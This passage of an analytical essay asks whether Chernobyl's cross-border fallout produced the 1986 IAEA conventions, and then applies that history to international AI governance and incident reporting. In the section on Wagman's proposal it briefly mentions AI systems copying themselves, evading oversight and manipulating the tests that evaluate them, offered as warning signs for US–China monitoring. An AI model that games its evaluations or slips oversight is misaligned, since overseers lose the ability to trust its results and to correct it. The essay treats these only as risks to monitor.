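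The table compares their text, the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), with the treaty that followed.

| | Guidelines of January 1985 | Early Notification Convention of 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None; governments may use them as a model | Binding on the parties |
| Who should hear of an accident | Neighbouring states | Any state that the release may affect, and the IAEA |
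| What triggers a report | A release that may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" | The same, in almost the same words |
| What the report contains | Facility, time and nature of the accident, release, weather, monitoring results, protective measures | The same items, plus the known or assumed cause |
| Contact points | Reachable at all hours | Reachable at all hours |

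The guidelines would not have helped Sweden much even if Moscow had followed them. In practice, a government was to notify a neighbour if a plant's emergency planning zone, the area for which authorities prepare protective measures in advance, crossed the border. Such zones usually extend for tens of kilometres, and in 1986 the nearest foreign border to Chernobyl was more than 400 km away. The drafters of the treaty dropped the idea that only neighbours were at risk, presumably because of the fallout. They had little else to invent, which largely explains how experts from 62 countries finished both treaties so quickly. A. O. Adede, a former head of the agency's legal department, called the result a landmark in treaty-making in his 1987 history of the negotiations.

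### Gorbachev's need for credibility

Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, thirteen months before the accident. He wanted arms control with the West, partly to spend less on weapons and reform the economy, and in January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. Western governments had little reason to trust such offers from a state that had hidden a burning reactor. In his television address of 14 May, he made his proposals on reactor safety, but he also extended a Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests and pressed the United States to join it.

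Soviet conduct in fields unaffected by the fallout fits this explanation. In February 1985, shortly before Gorbachev took office, Moscow agreed to let IAEA inspectors check nuclear material at some of its civilian plants, though as a nuclear-weapon state it had no legal duty to do so. In September 1986, days before the special session in Vienna, it accepted an agreement in Stockholm that let foreign officers inspect military exercises on Soviet territory and gave it no right to refuse. A government willing to show NATO its manoeuvres would probably have signed a mild treaty on reporting accidents even without the fallout.

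Soviet openness had limits. The organisations that developed the Chernobyl type of reactor had also worked on nuclear weapons, and according to the Sakharov Foundation's *Chernobyl* they brought the same extreme secrecy to the reactor. Fischer saw a dramatic change at the Vienna meeting of August 1986, where Soviet experts spoke freely about most of the reactor's defects, but he noticed that they still tended to blame the operators. The authorities had known for years that the design was weak. Accidents at Leningrad in 1975 and Chernobyl in 1982 had given warning, and in 1983 staff at a plant in Lithuania had discovered the control rod fault that probably helped to cause the disaster. So much more information emerged after the meeting that INSAG revised its account of the accident in 1992. Moscow had revealed enough in 1986 to win Western praise but had withheld some of the worst facts, as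 one might expect if its aim was credibility.

But the accident also caused some of the reform. In April 1986 Gorbachev's government behaved much as its predecessors would have. The historian Serhii Plokhy argues in *Chernobyl* (2018) that the disaster and the cover-up pushed the Soviet Union towards openness and helped turn Ukrainians against Moscow. Fischer leaned the same way, though he thought any judgement of the political impact had to be speculative. If the discovery of the fallout abroad shamed Gorbachev into candour, then fallout led to the treaties partly through candour, and the two explanations are compatible. But the accident cannot have caused the whole change, because the inspection agreement of 1985 and the disarmament proposals came before it.

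### Protecting nuclear power

At the drafters' last session, on 15 August 1986, several experts were open about wanting to save nuclear energy. Their statements appear in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). Poland's expert thought the conventions were necessary for the further use of nuclear power, and Indonesia's hoped they would restore confidence in it. Italy's wanted a much stronger treaty because his government could hardly go on building reactors against the public's wishes. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the following year, and the country gave up its four plants.

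Three Mile Island had already shown that a loss of confidence could reduce demand for reactors. According to Fischer, the accident injured nobody and released no significant radiation beyond the plant. Yet in 1979 customers around the world cancelled orders for 14 reactors and placed only eight new ones. Fear of another loss of confidence later led reactor operators to found WANO. If the same fear produced the treaties, fallout could win a country's support for them by frightening its voters, even if it never reached that country.

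The IAEA had its own reasons to seek cooperation after Chernobyl. In *Inspectors for Peace* (2022), the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich examines the agency's double task of promoting nuclear technology and guarding against its military use. *Roundtable Review 15-24* (Rentetzi, Buns and colleagues, 2024), a discussion of her book, highlights her observation that the agency used its relations with Moscow after Chernobyl to present itself as neutral ground for East and West. With that ambition, and with drafts that governments had been declining since the 1960s, the agency was bound to make the most of the accident. Röhrlich was not writing a history of nuclear safety, however, so her evidence on the treaties is indirect.

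Austria, Ireland and Luxembourg had no nuclear power to protect, and all three asked for more than the treaties gave them, so commercial interest does not explain their position. Luxembourg had one of the world's largest nuclear plants just across its border, and its expert objected that a country could cause an accident, help a victim and then bill the victim for the help. These governments wanted protection from other countries' reactors, as the shared-danger account predicts. They got their treaties, but largely on terms acceptable to the nuclear states.

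### How little the treaties require

The hardest argument in the drafting group was over weapons. India, Argentina, France, Greece, Iran, Japan and Spain proposed that states should have to report every kind of nuclear accident that might affect another country. France had nuclear weapons, and Spain had experienced a weapons accident in 1966, when an American bomber crashed there and two of its bombs scattered plutonium around the village of Palomares. The United States objected on national security grounds and argued that the hazard was too small to need detailed rules. Until the day before the last session, its expert had orders to keep weapons out of the treaty. The compromise was the article under which states "may" report other accidents. India's expert accepted it but complained of "congenital defects" that would let some countries do as they liked while the rest of the world conformed.

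Even for reactors, the country that has had the accident judges whether it has a duty to report. Norbert Pelzer, a German specialist in nuclear law who contributed to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA volume, argues that the convention therefore creates "obligations for the willing only". Moscow maintained in 1986 that the release was harmless to other states. Had the convention already been in force, Pelzer argues, the Soviet Union would probably have stayed silent and would have broken no rule.

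The drafters had seen the problem. Switzerland proposed requiring a government to notify others whenever an accident led it to protect its own population. The Dutch expert thought the final wording already implied this for any accident that set off an extensive emergency response outside the plant. On that reading, the Soviet Union would have had to report by 27 April, when it evacuated Pripyat, the town next to the reactor. But this was one delegation's opinion, and the treaty has no such rule.

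Smaller omissions also weakened the result. Argentina regretted the loss of an article under which countries downwind would have sent the IAEA their measurements, so that others could follow the cloud. France declared that a state could withhold information if its national security was at risk. The agency's working draft of the Assistance Convention required a state asked for help to use its "best endeavours" to provide it. The drafters removed this requirement, although Blix had told them that it would be a genuine obligation but one that "does not go very far".

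Neither treaty gives anyone a right to inspect a reactor. The IAEA once had something close to that right. Its founders expected it to supply much of the world's nuclear material and to check the safety of what it supplied, and in 1960 its Board authorised up to two safety inspections a year at each operation the agency helped. Fischer recounts that the agency never formally appointed any safety inspectors, and in 1976 the Board replaced the inspections with advisory visits that needed the host's agreement. After Chernobyl, governments asked for more visits but kept them voluntary. International lawyers writing about the accident in the following years, such as Philippe Sands and Alan Boyle, pointed out that there were no enforceable safety standards and no working system for making the responsible state pay.

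The Convention on Nuclear Safety went further in 1994, at least on paper. Each party must have a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power, review the safety of its existing plants and, as soon as practically possible, close any plant it cannot bring up to standard. But the treaty largely leaves each party to set that standard. The group that drafted it refused even to refer to the IAEA's safety codes, because it feared fixing rules that would soon need changing. In the preamble, reproduced in *Nuclear Safety* (2019), the parties acknowledge that accidents can have effects across borders and reaffirm that responsibility rests with the state where the plant stands.

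Peer review, at least every three years, is the treaty's only regular check. The other parties can embarrass a government but cannot order it to act. By April 1997, six countries with power reactors had not ratified the treaty, among them the United States and Ukraine, whose reactor accidents had done most to prompt it.

Pelzer himself thinks lawyers can be too hard on the treaties. Before 1986, a country hit by fallout could appeal only to vague principles such as good neighbourliness. The treaties gave it a text to cite and encouraged neighbours to agree on more detailed rules, which many did. He also doubts that a large group of states could have agreed on anything stronger during the Cold War.

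Governments' voluntary cooperation was more impressive than what they promised in treaties. By the end of 1995, the IAEA's operational safety teams had made 79 visits to 69 plants, and Belgium, India and Kazakhstan were the only member states with working power reactors that had never received one. But the teams came only by invitation, so a government that wanted to hide a badly run plant could choose not to invite them.

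### Six comparison cases

If shared danger drives cooperation, agreements should tend to follow harm that crosses borders. The rival explanation predicts that they follow political thaws and threats to an industry, whether or not harm has crossed a border. Six other cases help to test these two explanations.

| Case | Harm across borders | Openness | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyshtym, 1957 | None known | Moscow hid the accident for over thirty years | No agreement |
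| Windscale, 1957 | Slight | Britain announced the fire but held back the full inquiry report | No agreement on accidents |
| Weapons tests, to 1963 | Worldwide | Other countries could detect the tests | Partial Test Ban Treaty |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None | Confused statements at first, then public inquiries | Guidelines and some agreements between neighbours |
| Acid rain, to 1979 | Severe in Scandinavia | Countries disputed who was to blame | Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution |
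| Fukushima, 2011 | Traces | Japan reported the accident at once but was slow to admit the meltdowns | A declaration without legal force |

The first two accidents happened within two weeks of each other, at plants that made plutonium for weapons. In September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a Soviet complex near Kyshtym in the Urals. It contaminated a strip about 300 km long, and the authorities moved about 10,000 people away, but the fallout came down inside the Soviet Union. American intelligence picked up reports of the accident and kept them secret until the 1970s. The United States had suffered no damage and had reactors of its own to defend, so it had little reason to publicize the accident. This weakens the idea that concern for the nuclear industry leads to cooperation, because when the public doesn't know about an accident, the same concern gives both rivals a reason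 to keep it secret.

In October 1957 a reactor at Windscale in north-west England caught fire. Britain banned the sale of milk from about 500 square kilometres around the site, and instruments on the continent detected the radioactive cloud. The cloud crossed borders, but no international agreement on accidents followed, perhaps simply because the doses abroad were tiny. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, also withheld the full report because he was trying to persuade the American Congress to share nuclear secrets with Britain again. He succeeded in 1958, but the resulting cooperation was between allies and about weapons.

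The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963, best fits the shared-danger account. Weapons tests had spread far more caesium-137 than Chernobyl later did. An American test in 1954 had contaminated Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and scientists were finding strontium-90 from the tests in children's teeth. The treaty bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It also bans any underground test that spreads radioactive debris beyond the testing state's territory.

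But by the time of the 1963 test ban treaty, people had known about the danger of fallout for nine years, and the superpowers had tested more heavily than ever in 1961 and 1962. They agreed to the treaty because they had almost gone to war over Cuba in October 1962 and wanted to reduce tension. They had also learned to test underground, which made the treaty easier to accept. It left ordinary underground tests legal, partly because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections each would allow on its territory. Both carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

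The Soviet Union did not need a reformer in charge to sign an environmental treaty with the West, as the agreement on acid rain shows. In the 1970s Scandinavian scientists traced the death of fish in their lakes to sulphur from power stations and factories abroad. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, proposed pan-European talks on the environment in 1975, mainly to keep up détente, the easing of Cold War tension. In November 1979 both blocs signed the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution. The harm was real and the damaged countries had pressed hard, but pollution was also a convenient subject for Soviet diplomats, who needed something on which East and West could agree.

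At first the air pollution treaty was as weak as the nuclear ones. Its parties promised to "endeavour to limit" pollution but set no numerical limits. Yet in 1985 about twenty of them agreed to cut their sulphur emissions, or the flow across their borders, by at least 30 per cent. A weak first treaty can therefore become a strict one. It helped that the pollution arrived every year and a shared network of monitoring stations measured it, whereas a reactor accident is a single event that governments can hope not to see again. The Soviet Union was a party to this convention when Chernobyl exploded, but Pelzer doubts that it covers radioactive pollution, and none of the later protocols does.

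The Fukushima accident happened after the Cold War and produced less cooperation than supporters of the first account might have hoped. In March 2011 a tsunami cut the power to the Japanese plant, and three reactor cores melted. UNSCEAR estimated that they released 6 to 20 PBq of caesium-137 into the air, less than a quarter of Chernobyl's release, and most of it blew over the Pacific. Switzerland then proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require that new plants be designed to avoid releases that cause long-term contamination outside the site. Owners would have had to apply the same objective when they improved existing plants, which would have been expensive for countries with many old reactors.

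A diplomatic conference met in Vienna in February 2015 to decide on the amendment. The United States, one of the main opponents, argued that ratification would take years and leave the parties under different rules. The conference could not reach consensus, so it adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which sets out similar principles without legal force and asks for reasonably practicable improvements to old plants. The IAEA's *International legal framework for nuclear safety* lists stronger peer review among the reforms that followed the accident.

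The European Union had written much the same objective into binding law in 2014. The contrast supports the view that shared danger leads to cooperation, because many European countries are close to one another's reactors and remember Chernobyl, while the United States has few neighbours with nuclear plants. But the EU also had courts and a long habit of making common rules, which the parties to the Vienna convention lacked.

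Countries that made agreements without prior harm were mainly friendly neighbours. Besides the Nordic agreement of 1963, the IAEA Bulletin lists deals that France made with Switzerland in 1979 and West Germany in 1981. France promised to tell them about any event, including military ones, that might have radiological effects across the border, except for what it had to keep secret. These deals fit the shared-danger account, because governments can act on harm they expect as well as harm they have suffered. No East–West pair in these cases went so far without actual damage first. For rivals, expecting harm seems to have been enough for the guidelines of 1985 but not for a treaty.

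All three binding agreements between the blocs, in 1963, 1979 and 1986, followed harm that crossed borders and came when Moscow wanted better relations with the West. Three cases are too few to tell which condition mattered more. Both seem to have been needed, since the test ban took a long time despite the harm, and Three Mile Island led to no binding agreement even though it happened during détente.

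### Why the drafts waited

Defenders of the first account can reasonably reply that governments needed more than a ready draft, since they could have signed one in 1967 or 1979 and did not. At the session of 15 August 1986, the American expert said that his government had made a proposal in 1981 and the agency had later issued its guidelines, but other countries had not been ready for conventions until the last few months. Austria's expert said that turning the guidelines into treaties had taken considerable political will. Ireland's expert said the work had gone quickly because the accident had forcefully alerted governments to long-range radioactive effects. *Nuclear Power Safety*, a report by the GAO, the American Congress's auditors, also singles out the radiation that crossed borders as proof that a nuclear accident was an international matter.

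Three Mile Island makes this reply persuasive. The same agency considered similar proposals after both accidents, and the nuclear industry was frightened both times. The Board chose guidelines after Three Mile Island, where the radiation stayed at the plant, but within four weeks of Chernobyl, which spread radiation across Europe, it asked for treaties. Soviet reform cannot account for the whole difference, because Western governments had also been reluctant. In the debate after Three Mile Island, France, West Germany, Canada and Britain all stressed that safety was ultimately a national responsibility.

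Soviet silence was another difference between the two accidents. Tadeusz Wojcik, whom Fischer cites, took the two-day delay as proof that guidelines were not enough and that governments needed a binding convention. But foreigners resented the silence largely because fallout had reached them and they had not been told. The Soviet government kept quiet about Kyshtym for three decades with almost no diplomatic consequences.

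The fallout therefore seems to have determined when governments signed, but to have had much less influence on the terms. At the August session, Austria's expert asked for urgent work on two unfinished matters: compensation for victims abroad and a common definition of "radiological safety significance", the phrase on which the duty to report depends. Switzerland, Canada and Portugal also wanted the definition. The Early Notification Convention now has 133 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, but its text still does not define the phrase.

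## Three answers on whether AI harm resembles fallout

Writers who apply the history of Chernobyl to AI draw one of three conclusions. Some expect an AI disaster to push rivals into cooperating, as Chernobyl's fallout did. Others think AI is too unlike nuclear technology for the precedent to help. A third group thinks governments could give AI harm some of fallout's useful properties by agreeing, before anything goes wrong, on what to monitor and report.

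### The prospect of an AI Chernobyl

In November 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist often called a godfather of AI, told the Guardian that "we'll see Chernobyl" that year or the next. *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he imagined an AI-powered attack on an energy system that caused a massive brownout and took down power grids or the financial system for a long time. He didn't necessarily mean a nuclear accident. He thought the world could recover, and that world leaders other than Donald Trump would then take notice. *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that he gave a similar warning to Channel 4 News later that month.

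Hinton's scenario covers both AI systems acting on their own and people using AI as a weapon. Only the first is much like Chernobyl, because nobody wanted the reactor to explode. A country under deliberate attack gains nothing from helping its attacker run AI more reliably.

In NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says the head of an AI company told him privately that the best case would be a disaster on Chernobyl's scale, because it "would get governments to regulate". NDTV reports that Russell also thought only such a disaster would make world leaders act. He asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk early, for each kind of consequence.

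Hinton and the unnamed executive expected governments to pay attention or to regulate, and a government can do both alone. Neither predicted that rivals would cooperate. After Three Mile Island, the United States reformed its own nuclear regulation, but no treaty followed.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) do make the further claim about rivals in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published by Chatham House, a research institute in London. They argue that binding international rules on AI are close to impossible at present. The United States is home to many of the leading companies and can regulate them itself if it wants to. China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Smaller powers worry more about losing access to the technology than about its dangers. A crisis could create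 a brief opportunity for agreement by forcing faster decisions, weakening the people who would normally block them and making inaction more damaging.

Much of the paper by Wilkinson and colleagues is about preparing for a crisis, though they do not wish for one. They want governments to have draft treaties ready, agree on "red lines" in advance, open back-channels and give formal emergency roles to AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. Their example of a ready draft is the American-led text for the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits a group of chemicals used as coolants. The text had existed for years before governments were willing to adopt it.

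They cite Chernobyl as a precedent, writing that it forced through binding conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked. This exaggerates the role of the Cold War, because Western governments had also been reluctant to accept such conventions after Three Mile Island. The advice about drafts fits what happened in 1986 better, since guidelines from 1984 and 1985 supplied most of the conventions' text.

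### Three crises in other fields

The Chatham House paper has only a few sentences on Chernobyl. Its detailed case studies are the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic.

The financial crisis began in the American mortgage market and destroyed more than $2 trillion of asset value around the world. Banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies at once, so they had reason to cooperate. Experts understood how the trouble spread from bank to bank, and central banks and finance ministries already had the authority to act. Governments created the Financial Stability Board out of an older forum, and regulators agreed on the Basel III rules, which set how much capital banks must hold. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that an AI crisis would most likely produce comprehensive rules if it damaged the economy or infrastructure of every major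 power and the necessary institutions already existed. They add that poorer countries had little say in the reforms but had to live with them. Rich economies dominated the bodies that wrote the rules, so the case is a weak test of cooperation between enemies.

Of the three cases, WannaCry is probably the most like harm from AI, because the damage came from software and spread unpredictably. WannaCry was ransomware, which locks a computer's files and demands payment. Within a day in May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries. British hospitals cancelled appointments and procedures, and the attack cost the National Health Service £92 million. An independent researcher stopped the spread by buying a domain name, and investigators later attributed the attack to a group linked to North Korea. Britain reorganised its response to cyber emergencies, but very little changed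 internationally, which Wilkinson and colleagues attribute to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction. The attack helped establish that hospitals should be off limits, though states had been developing UN norms for cyberspace since 2015. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that technical experts can handle a narrow crisis quickly and informally, and that countries need international channels in place before an attack crosses borders.

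COVID-19 is their example of failure. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths run from 19 to 36 million. Although the danger was shared, governments argued about where the virus came from and competed for vaccines, while the World Health Organization could not enforce anything. The authors infer that a crisis is least likely to lead to good rules when its origin is disputed, people distrust the experts, and governments can blame particular actors rather than admit that everyone is vulnerable.

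Wilkinson and colleagues derive four favourable conditions from these cases: the problem is undeniable, the harm falls equally on all the major powers, experts in the field already have authority, and mechanisms for coordination already exist.

Chernobyl did not harm the rivals equally. Most of the caesium that fell on Europe landed in the Soviet Union, almost none reached the United States, and everyone could blame Moscow. The rivals still signed treaties in 1986, so equal harm can't be necessary for every kind of agreement, though unequal harm may help to explain why those treaties required so little.

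### Which warning shots led to agreements

People who work on AI policy call an event a "warning shot" if it makes an extreme future risk vivid without being a global catastrophe itself. The newsletter *The Option Space* published a study of when such events have led to international agreements. It opens with a hypothetical AI system that shuts down electrical grids in several countries for a week, then compares four historical cases to judge whether governments would respond with an agreement.

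| Warning shot | Agreement that followed | What helped or hindered |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No treaty | No harm abroad, and a problem the United States could fix alone |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Two treaties within five months | Harm abroad from a known source, and an agency both blocs belonged to |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Years of preparation by the UN's environment agency, and substitutes for the harmful chemicals |
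| COVID-19, from 2019 | Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | Disputed origin, rivalry between governments and competition for vaccines |

According to the study, agreements are more likely when a capable institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' political incentives are aligned, and a workable solution is available. AI does badly by these standards. No international body combines technical knowledge of AI with the diplomatic standing that the IAEA had in 1986. After an AI failure, people might also disagree about whether to blame the model, the company that deployed it or an attacker who misused it. The study therefore concludes that narrow responses to particular incidents are more likely than one comprehensive treaty.

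Four cases cannot show which of five conditions matter, especially since the cases were chosen partly because people in AI policy already talk about them. The condition about incentives is also close to a truism, because governments whose incentives are aligned have already overcome the main obstacle to agreeing. Still, the conditions about borders and causes match the three properties of fallout. Chernobyl also supports the study's requirement that harm cross borders, rather than the Chatham House paper's stronger requirement that it fall equally.

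An event also has to be recognised as a warning. According to the study, even dramatic harm from AI may not be seen as one unless the public is already prepared to see it that way. Wilkinson and colleagues likewise think that framing determines whether people treat an incident as an isolated failure or a sign of a bigger threat. A reader commenting on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the writer Gwern's objection that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact". Gwern was discussing the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, which some people took as a sign of worse to come and others as a minor, easily patched bug. There was less room for such disagreement in 1986, because Swedes and Russians got the same reading from a Geiger counter. Even so, the Soviet government maintained that the release was harmless to other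 states.

### Why critics reject the comparison

Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, gave an early statement of the opposing view, also for Chatham House. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the UN Secretary-General had both suggested an agency for AI similar to the IAEA. Afina and Lewis replied that a country cannot build a nuclear weapon without special materials, such as plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which inspectors can detect even in tiny amounts. AI, they argued, is software with many uses, which makes it very hard to contain, especially when developers release it openly. Afina and Lewis also wrote that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had proved the danger of nuclear weapons, while there was not yet any hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. They preferred to borrow from drug regulation, which approves products in stages, and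 from the UN's scientific panel on climate change.

The argument about catastrophe does little to weaken the Chernobyl comparison, because governments wanted a treaty even though fallout gave the average person in the rest of Europe a small dose. The argument about traces matters more. Afina and Lewis made it when discussing inspections for weapons material, but it also applies to Chernobyl, since Sweden detected the accident from measurable traces.

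In *AI and the A-bomb*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Klyman and Piliero (2024) stressed how widely AI development has spread. In 2023 companies built 51 notable AI models and governments built two. Developers publish the files of open-weight models for download, and anyone with a copy can cheaply remove the safeguards by training the model further. Klyman and Piliero also argued that nuclear technology has a firm line between peaceful and military uses, whereas the same AI model might help a chemist find a drug or a terrorist make a nerve agent. They accepted that advanced AI resembles nuclear technology in one important way, because it needs scarce physical inputs, in this case specialised chips. The United States and China controlled more than two thirds of the world's supply of computing power.

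Elisabeth Röhrlich, the historian of the IAEA, doubts that the nuclear line was ever so firm. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she argues that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons involved disagreement about where the line lay, which states settled through long political and technical negotiation. She is equally sceptical that a shock will produce good rules. The IAEA was founded more than a decade after Hiroshima, and governments adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable. She thinks history can offer lessons but not a plan to copy.

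Some of the critics' objections also weaken when one compares AI with reactors instead of bombs. Private companies run many reactors, but the Early Notification Convention requires the state to report accidents, whoever owns the plant. Klyman and Piliero suggest a similar rule for AI, based on the Outer Space Treaty, which makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space. The spread of AI is harder to deal with. Unlike a reactor, which has a fixed location and an operator, an open-weight model can run on suitable hardware anywhere, and its developer may not know who is using it.

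### When safety costs a lead

The hardest objection for supporters of the comparison is that countries want AI for an advantage over their rivals. Wilkinson and colleagues make this point themselves when they explain the deadlock. Washington and Beijing both hope that a sufficiently advanced system would give its owner a strategic lead that no one else could match. Soviet leaders badly wanted nuclear electricity, but nobody expected it to decide the Cold War.

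The example of countries A and B, each deciding whether to pay 10 for precautions, shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that a country that takes precautions alone also falls behind, losing *r* to its rival. If both take precautions, neither falls behind and each still gains 5, but a country that cheats gets 7.5 + *r* in the first year instead of 7.5. The threat of future losses deters it only if δ, the value today of a benefit of 1 due next year, is at least 1 − 5/(7.5 + *r*). That minimum is one third if *r* is 0, 0.71 if *r* is 10, and 0.9 if *r* is 42.5. If the lead is decisive, the threat may not work at all, because the country that fell behind may never be able to retaliate.

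Both countries are still better off if both take precautions than if neither does, whatever the value of *r*. But the prospect of an advantage makes this shared interest harder to act on, because each side needs more assurance that the other is complying. These numbers, like the earlier ones, are invented, and nobody knows how large *r* is for AI.

Military AI is an extreme case. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre on nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University, examined 128 arms control treaties from between 1817 and 2021 and found that 40 per cent of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. It calls military AI "comparatively invisible" and thinks the technology is improving too fast for diplomats to follow. However, weapons are meant to harm rivals, so this evidence is more relevant to arms control than to accidents.

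### What researchers have taken from nuclear history

The concentration on weapons is typical of the field. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, carried out a systematic review of the literature. Hatz searched two databases of scholarly work, a preprint server and the open web for articles and reports in English, and then followed up the reference lists. A work qualified if it was mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz excluded works that did not engage properly with a nuclear case or theory, that made no recommendations for AI, or that only argued for extending existing law to particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons. That left 43 works, which Hatz sorted by the problem they address:

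- the early years of nuclear technology, including physicists' attempts to keep fission research secret and the failed Baruch Plan to put the technology under international control;
- security and strategy, including arms races, deterrence and efforts to stop the spread of weapons;
- international institutions and agreements, above all the IAEA and the verification of arms control;
- safety regulation within a single country.

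Reactor safety appears mainly in the last group. Researchers in that group study how nuclear regulators oversee companies, how the law assigns liability for accidents and how operators report incidents, and they recommend similar arrangements for AI. When they discuss relations between rival states, they draw mostly on weapons. The review mentions neither Chernobyl nor the 1986 treaties. The closest work it covers is Ding's 2024 study of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing complex safety technology took a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. But one of the lessons for AI concerns permissive action links, which are electronic locks on nuclear weapons.

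The search may have missed some work on reactors, since the search terms Hatz gives as examples include "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "atoms for peace" but none about accidents or reactor safety. The review also came out before the Chatham House paper. Even so, a literature of 43 works that never led the reviewer to Chernobyl has a large gap, because the accident is the obvious case of rivals agreeing on safety after one of them harmed others by mistake.

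Several of the works discuss mutual vulnerability, but only to attack. Hatz reports Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that the superpowers could agree on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only once each was vulnerable to the other's nuclear weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues think a similar basis for agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share a view of what a stable situation would look like. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that rivals deter one another from seizing dominance through superhuman AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. A country's safety would then depend on being able to damage its rival's AI, rather than on its rival's technology working properly, as it did with Chernobyl. Policies based on the two ideas could conflict, because a laboratory that fears sabotage has good reason to keep foreign safety experts out.

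Hatz defends the nuclear analogy against the critics by pointing out that much of its usefulness does not depend on AI closely resembling nuclear technology. The analogy supplies concepts such as deterrence, warns against past mistakes and makes ambitious proposals respectable. This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history. But the argument from Chernobyl is a prediction that rivals will cooperate because a harm has certain properties, so it fails if AI harm lacks them.

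### Building the likeness beforehand

Even if AI harm does not naturally resemble fallout, governments might be able to make it easier to see and trace. Two precedents are the acid rain treaty's shared monitoring stations and the Early Notification Convention's article on radiation monitoring for exposed neighbours.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes something of this sort for AI. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School who used to run Israel's authority against money laundering, assumes that the two countries will go on disagreeing about privacy, censorship and military uses. She thinks they can nevertheless agree that neither wants to lose control of a system that copies itself, builds its own successors, evades oversight or makes a biological attack possible. They should therefore settle in advance which developments count as early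 warnings. Her suggestions include:

- fast growth in the share of AI research that AI carries out by itself;
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate the tests that evaluate them;
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities;
- unusual increases in the use of computing power;
- ways of building AI that make it harder for people to see what a system is doing.

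If both countries saw from the signs that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, they would slow or pause specified steps in development. Wagman considers this more realistic than a permanent speed limit. She accepts that verification can't be perfect, and wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is the better choice. Quick detection would help here for the same reason as in the example of A and B.

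Wagman's proposal is more ambitious than the treaties of 1986, because it deals with prevention. Detecting her warning signs would also require access to the laboratories, because an outsider might notice a huge new data centre but would not know that a model had tried to manipulate its tests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, but Wagman recognises that this would not by itself reassure a foreign government.

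In *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, Yang (2026) argues that diplomats and commentators are wrong to use the hotline between Washington and Moscow as the standard for a channel for reporting AI incidents. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed such a channel at a summit in Washington that ended two days before Yang wrote. A hotline suits nuclear arsenals, which belong to a few states, sit in known places and have a clear chain of command. Most AI risk has none of these features. Models from one country quickly spread across the world. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many different models, Chinese models went from a small minority of the traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September, and some American companies use them too. Yang would prefer an early-warning system that treats AI risk like a disease, which can turn up anywhere.

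The comparison with disease answers the critics' point about diffusion better than the reactor comparison does, because health officials can look for a pathogen wherever it appears without first knowing its source. But disease surveillance has a mixed record. Governments strengthened the international rules on reporting outbreaks after the SARS outbreak of 2003, and those rules were in force when COVID-19 appeared, but they did not prevent the quarrels that followed. A country can learn from good monitoring that it has been harmed and still not get its rival to cooperate.

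Klyman and Piliero belong partly in this camp, despite their criticism of the nuclear analogy. They suggest adapting the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies restricted dangerous behaviour and gave notice of dangerous manoeuvres. A similar agreement on AI could require countries to report dangerous incidents or the start of a large training run, the costly process that produces a new model. As with Yang's early-warning system, governments would have to share information but could still develop what they like.

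History offers some support for agreeing early, though more for agreeing on notification than on limits. Notification guidelines existed in 1985, before Chernobyl, but governments made them binding only after the fallout. The ozone treaty is more encouraging, because governments adopted binding limits after scientists had measured the damage to the atmosphere but before it had caused an obvious disaster on the ground. However, those governments had affordable substitutes for the chemicals, and nobody has yet offered the United States or China anything to replace the advantage of leading in AI.

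### Where the three answers part

Four questions divide these writers, and evidence from actual AI incidents and diplomacy bears on each of them.

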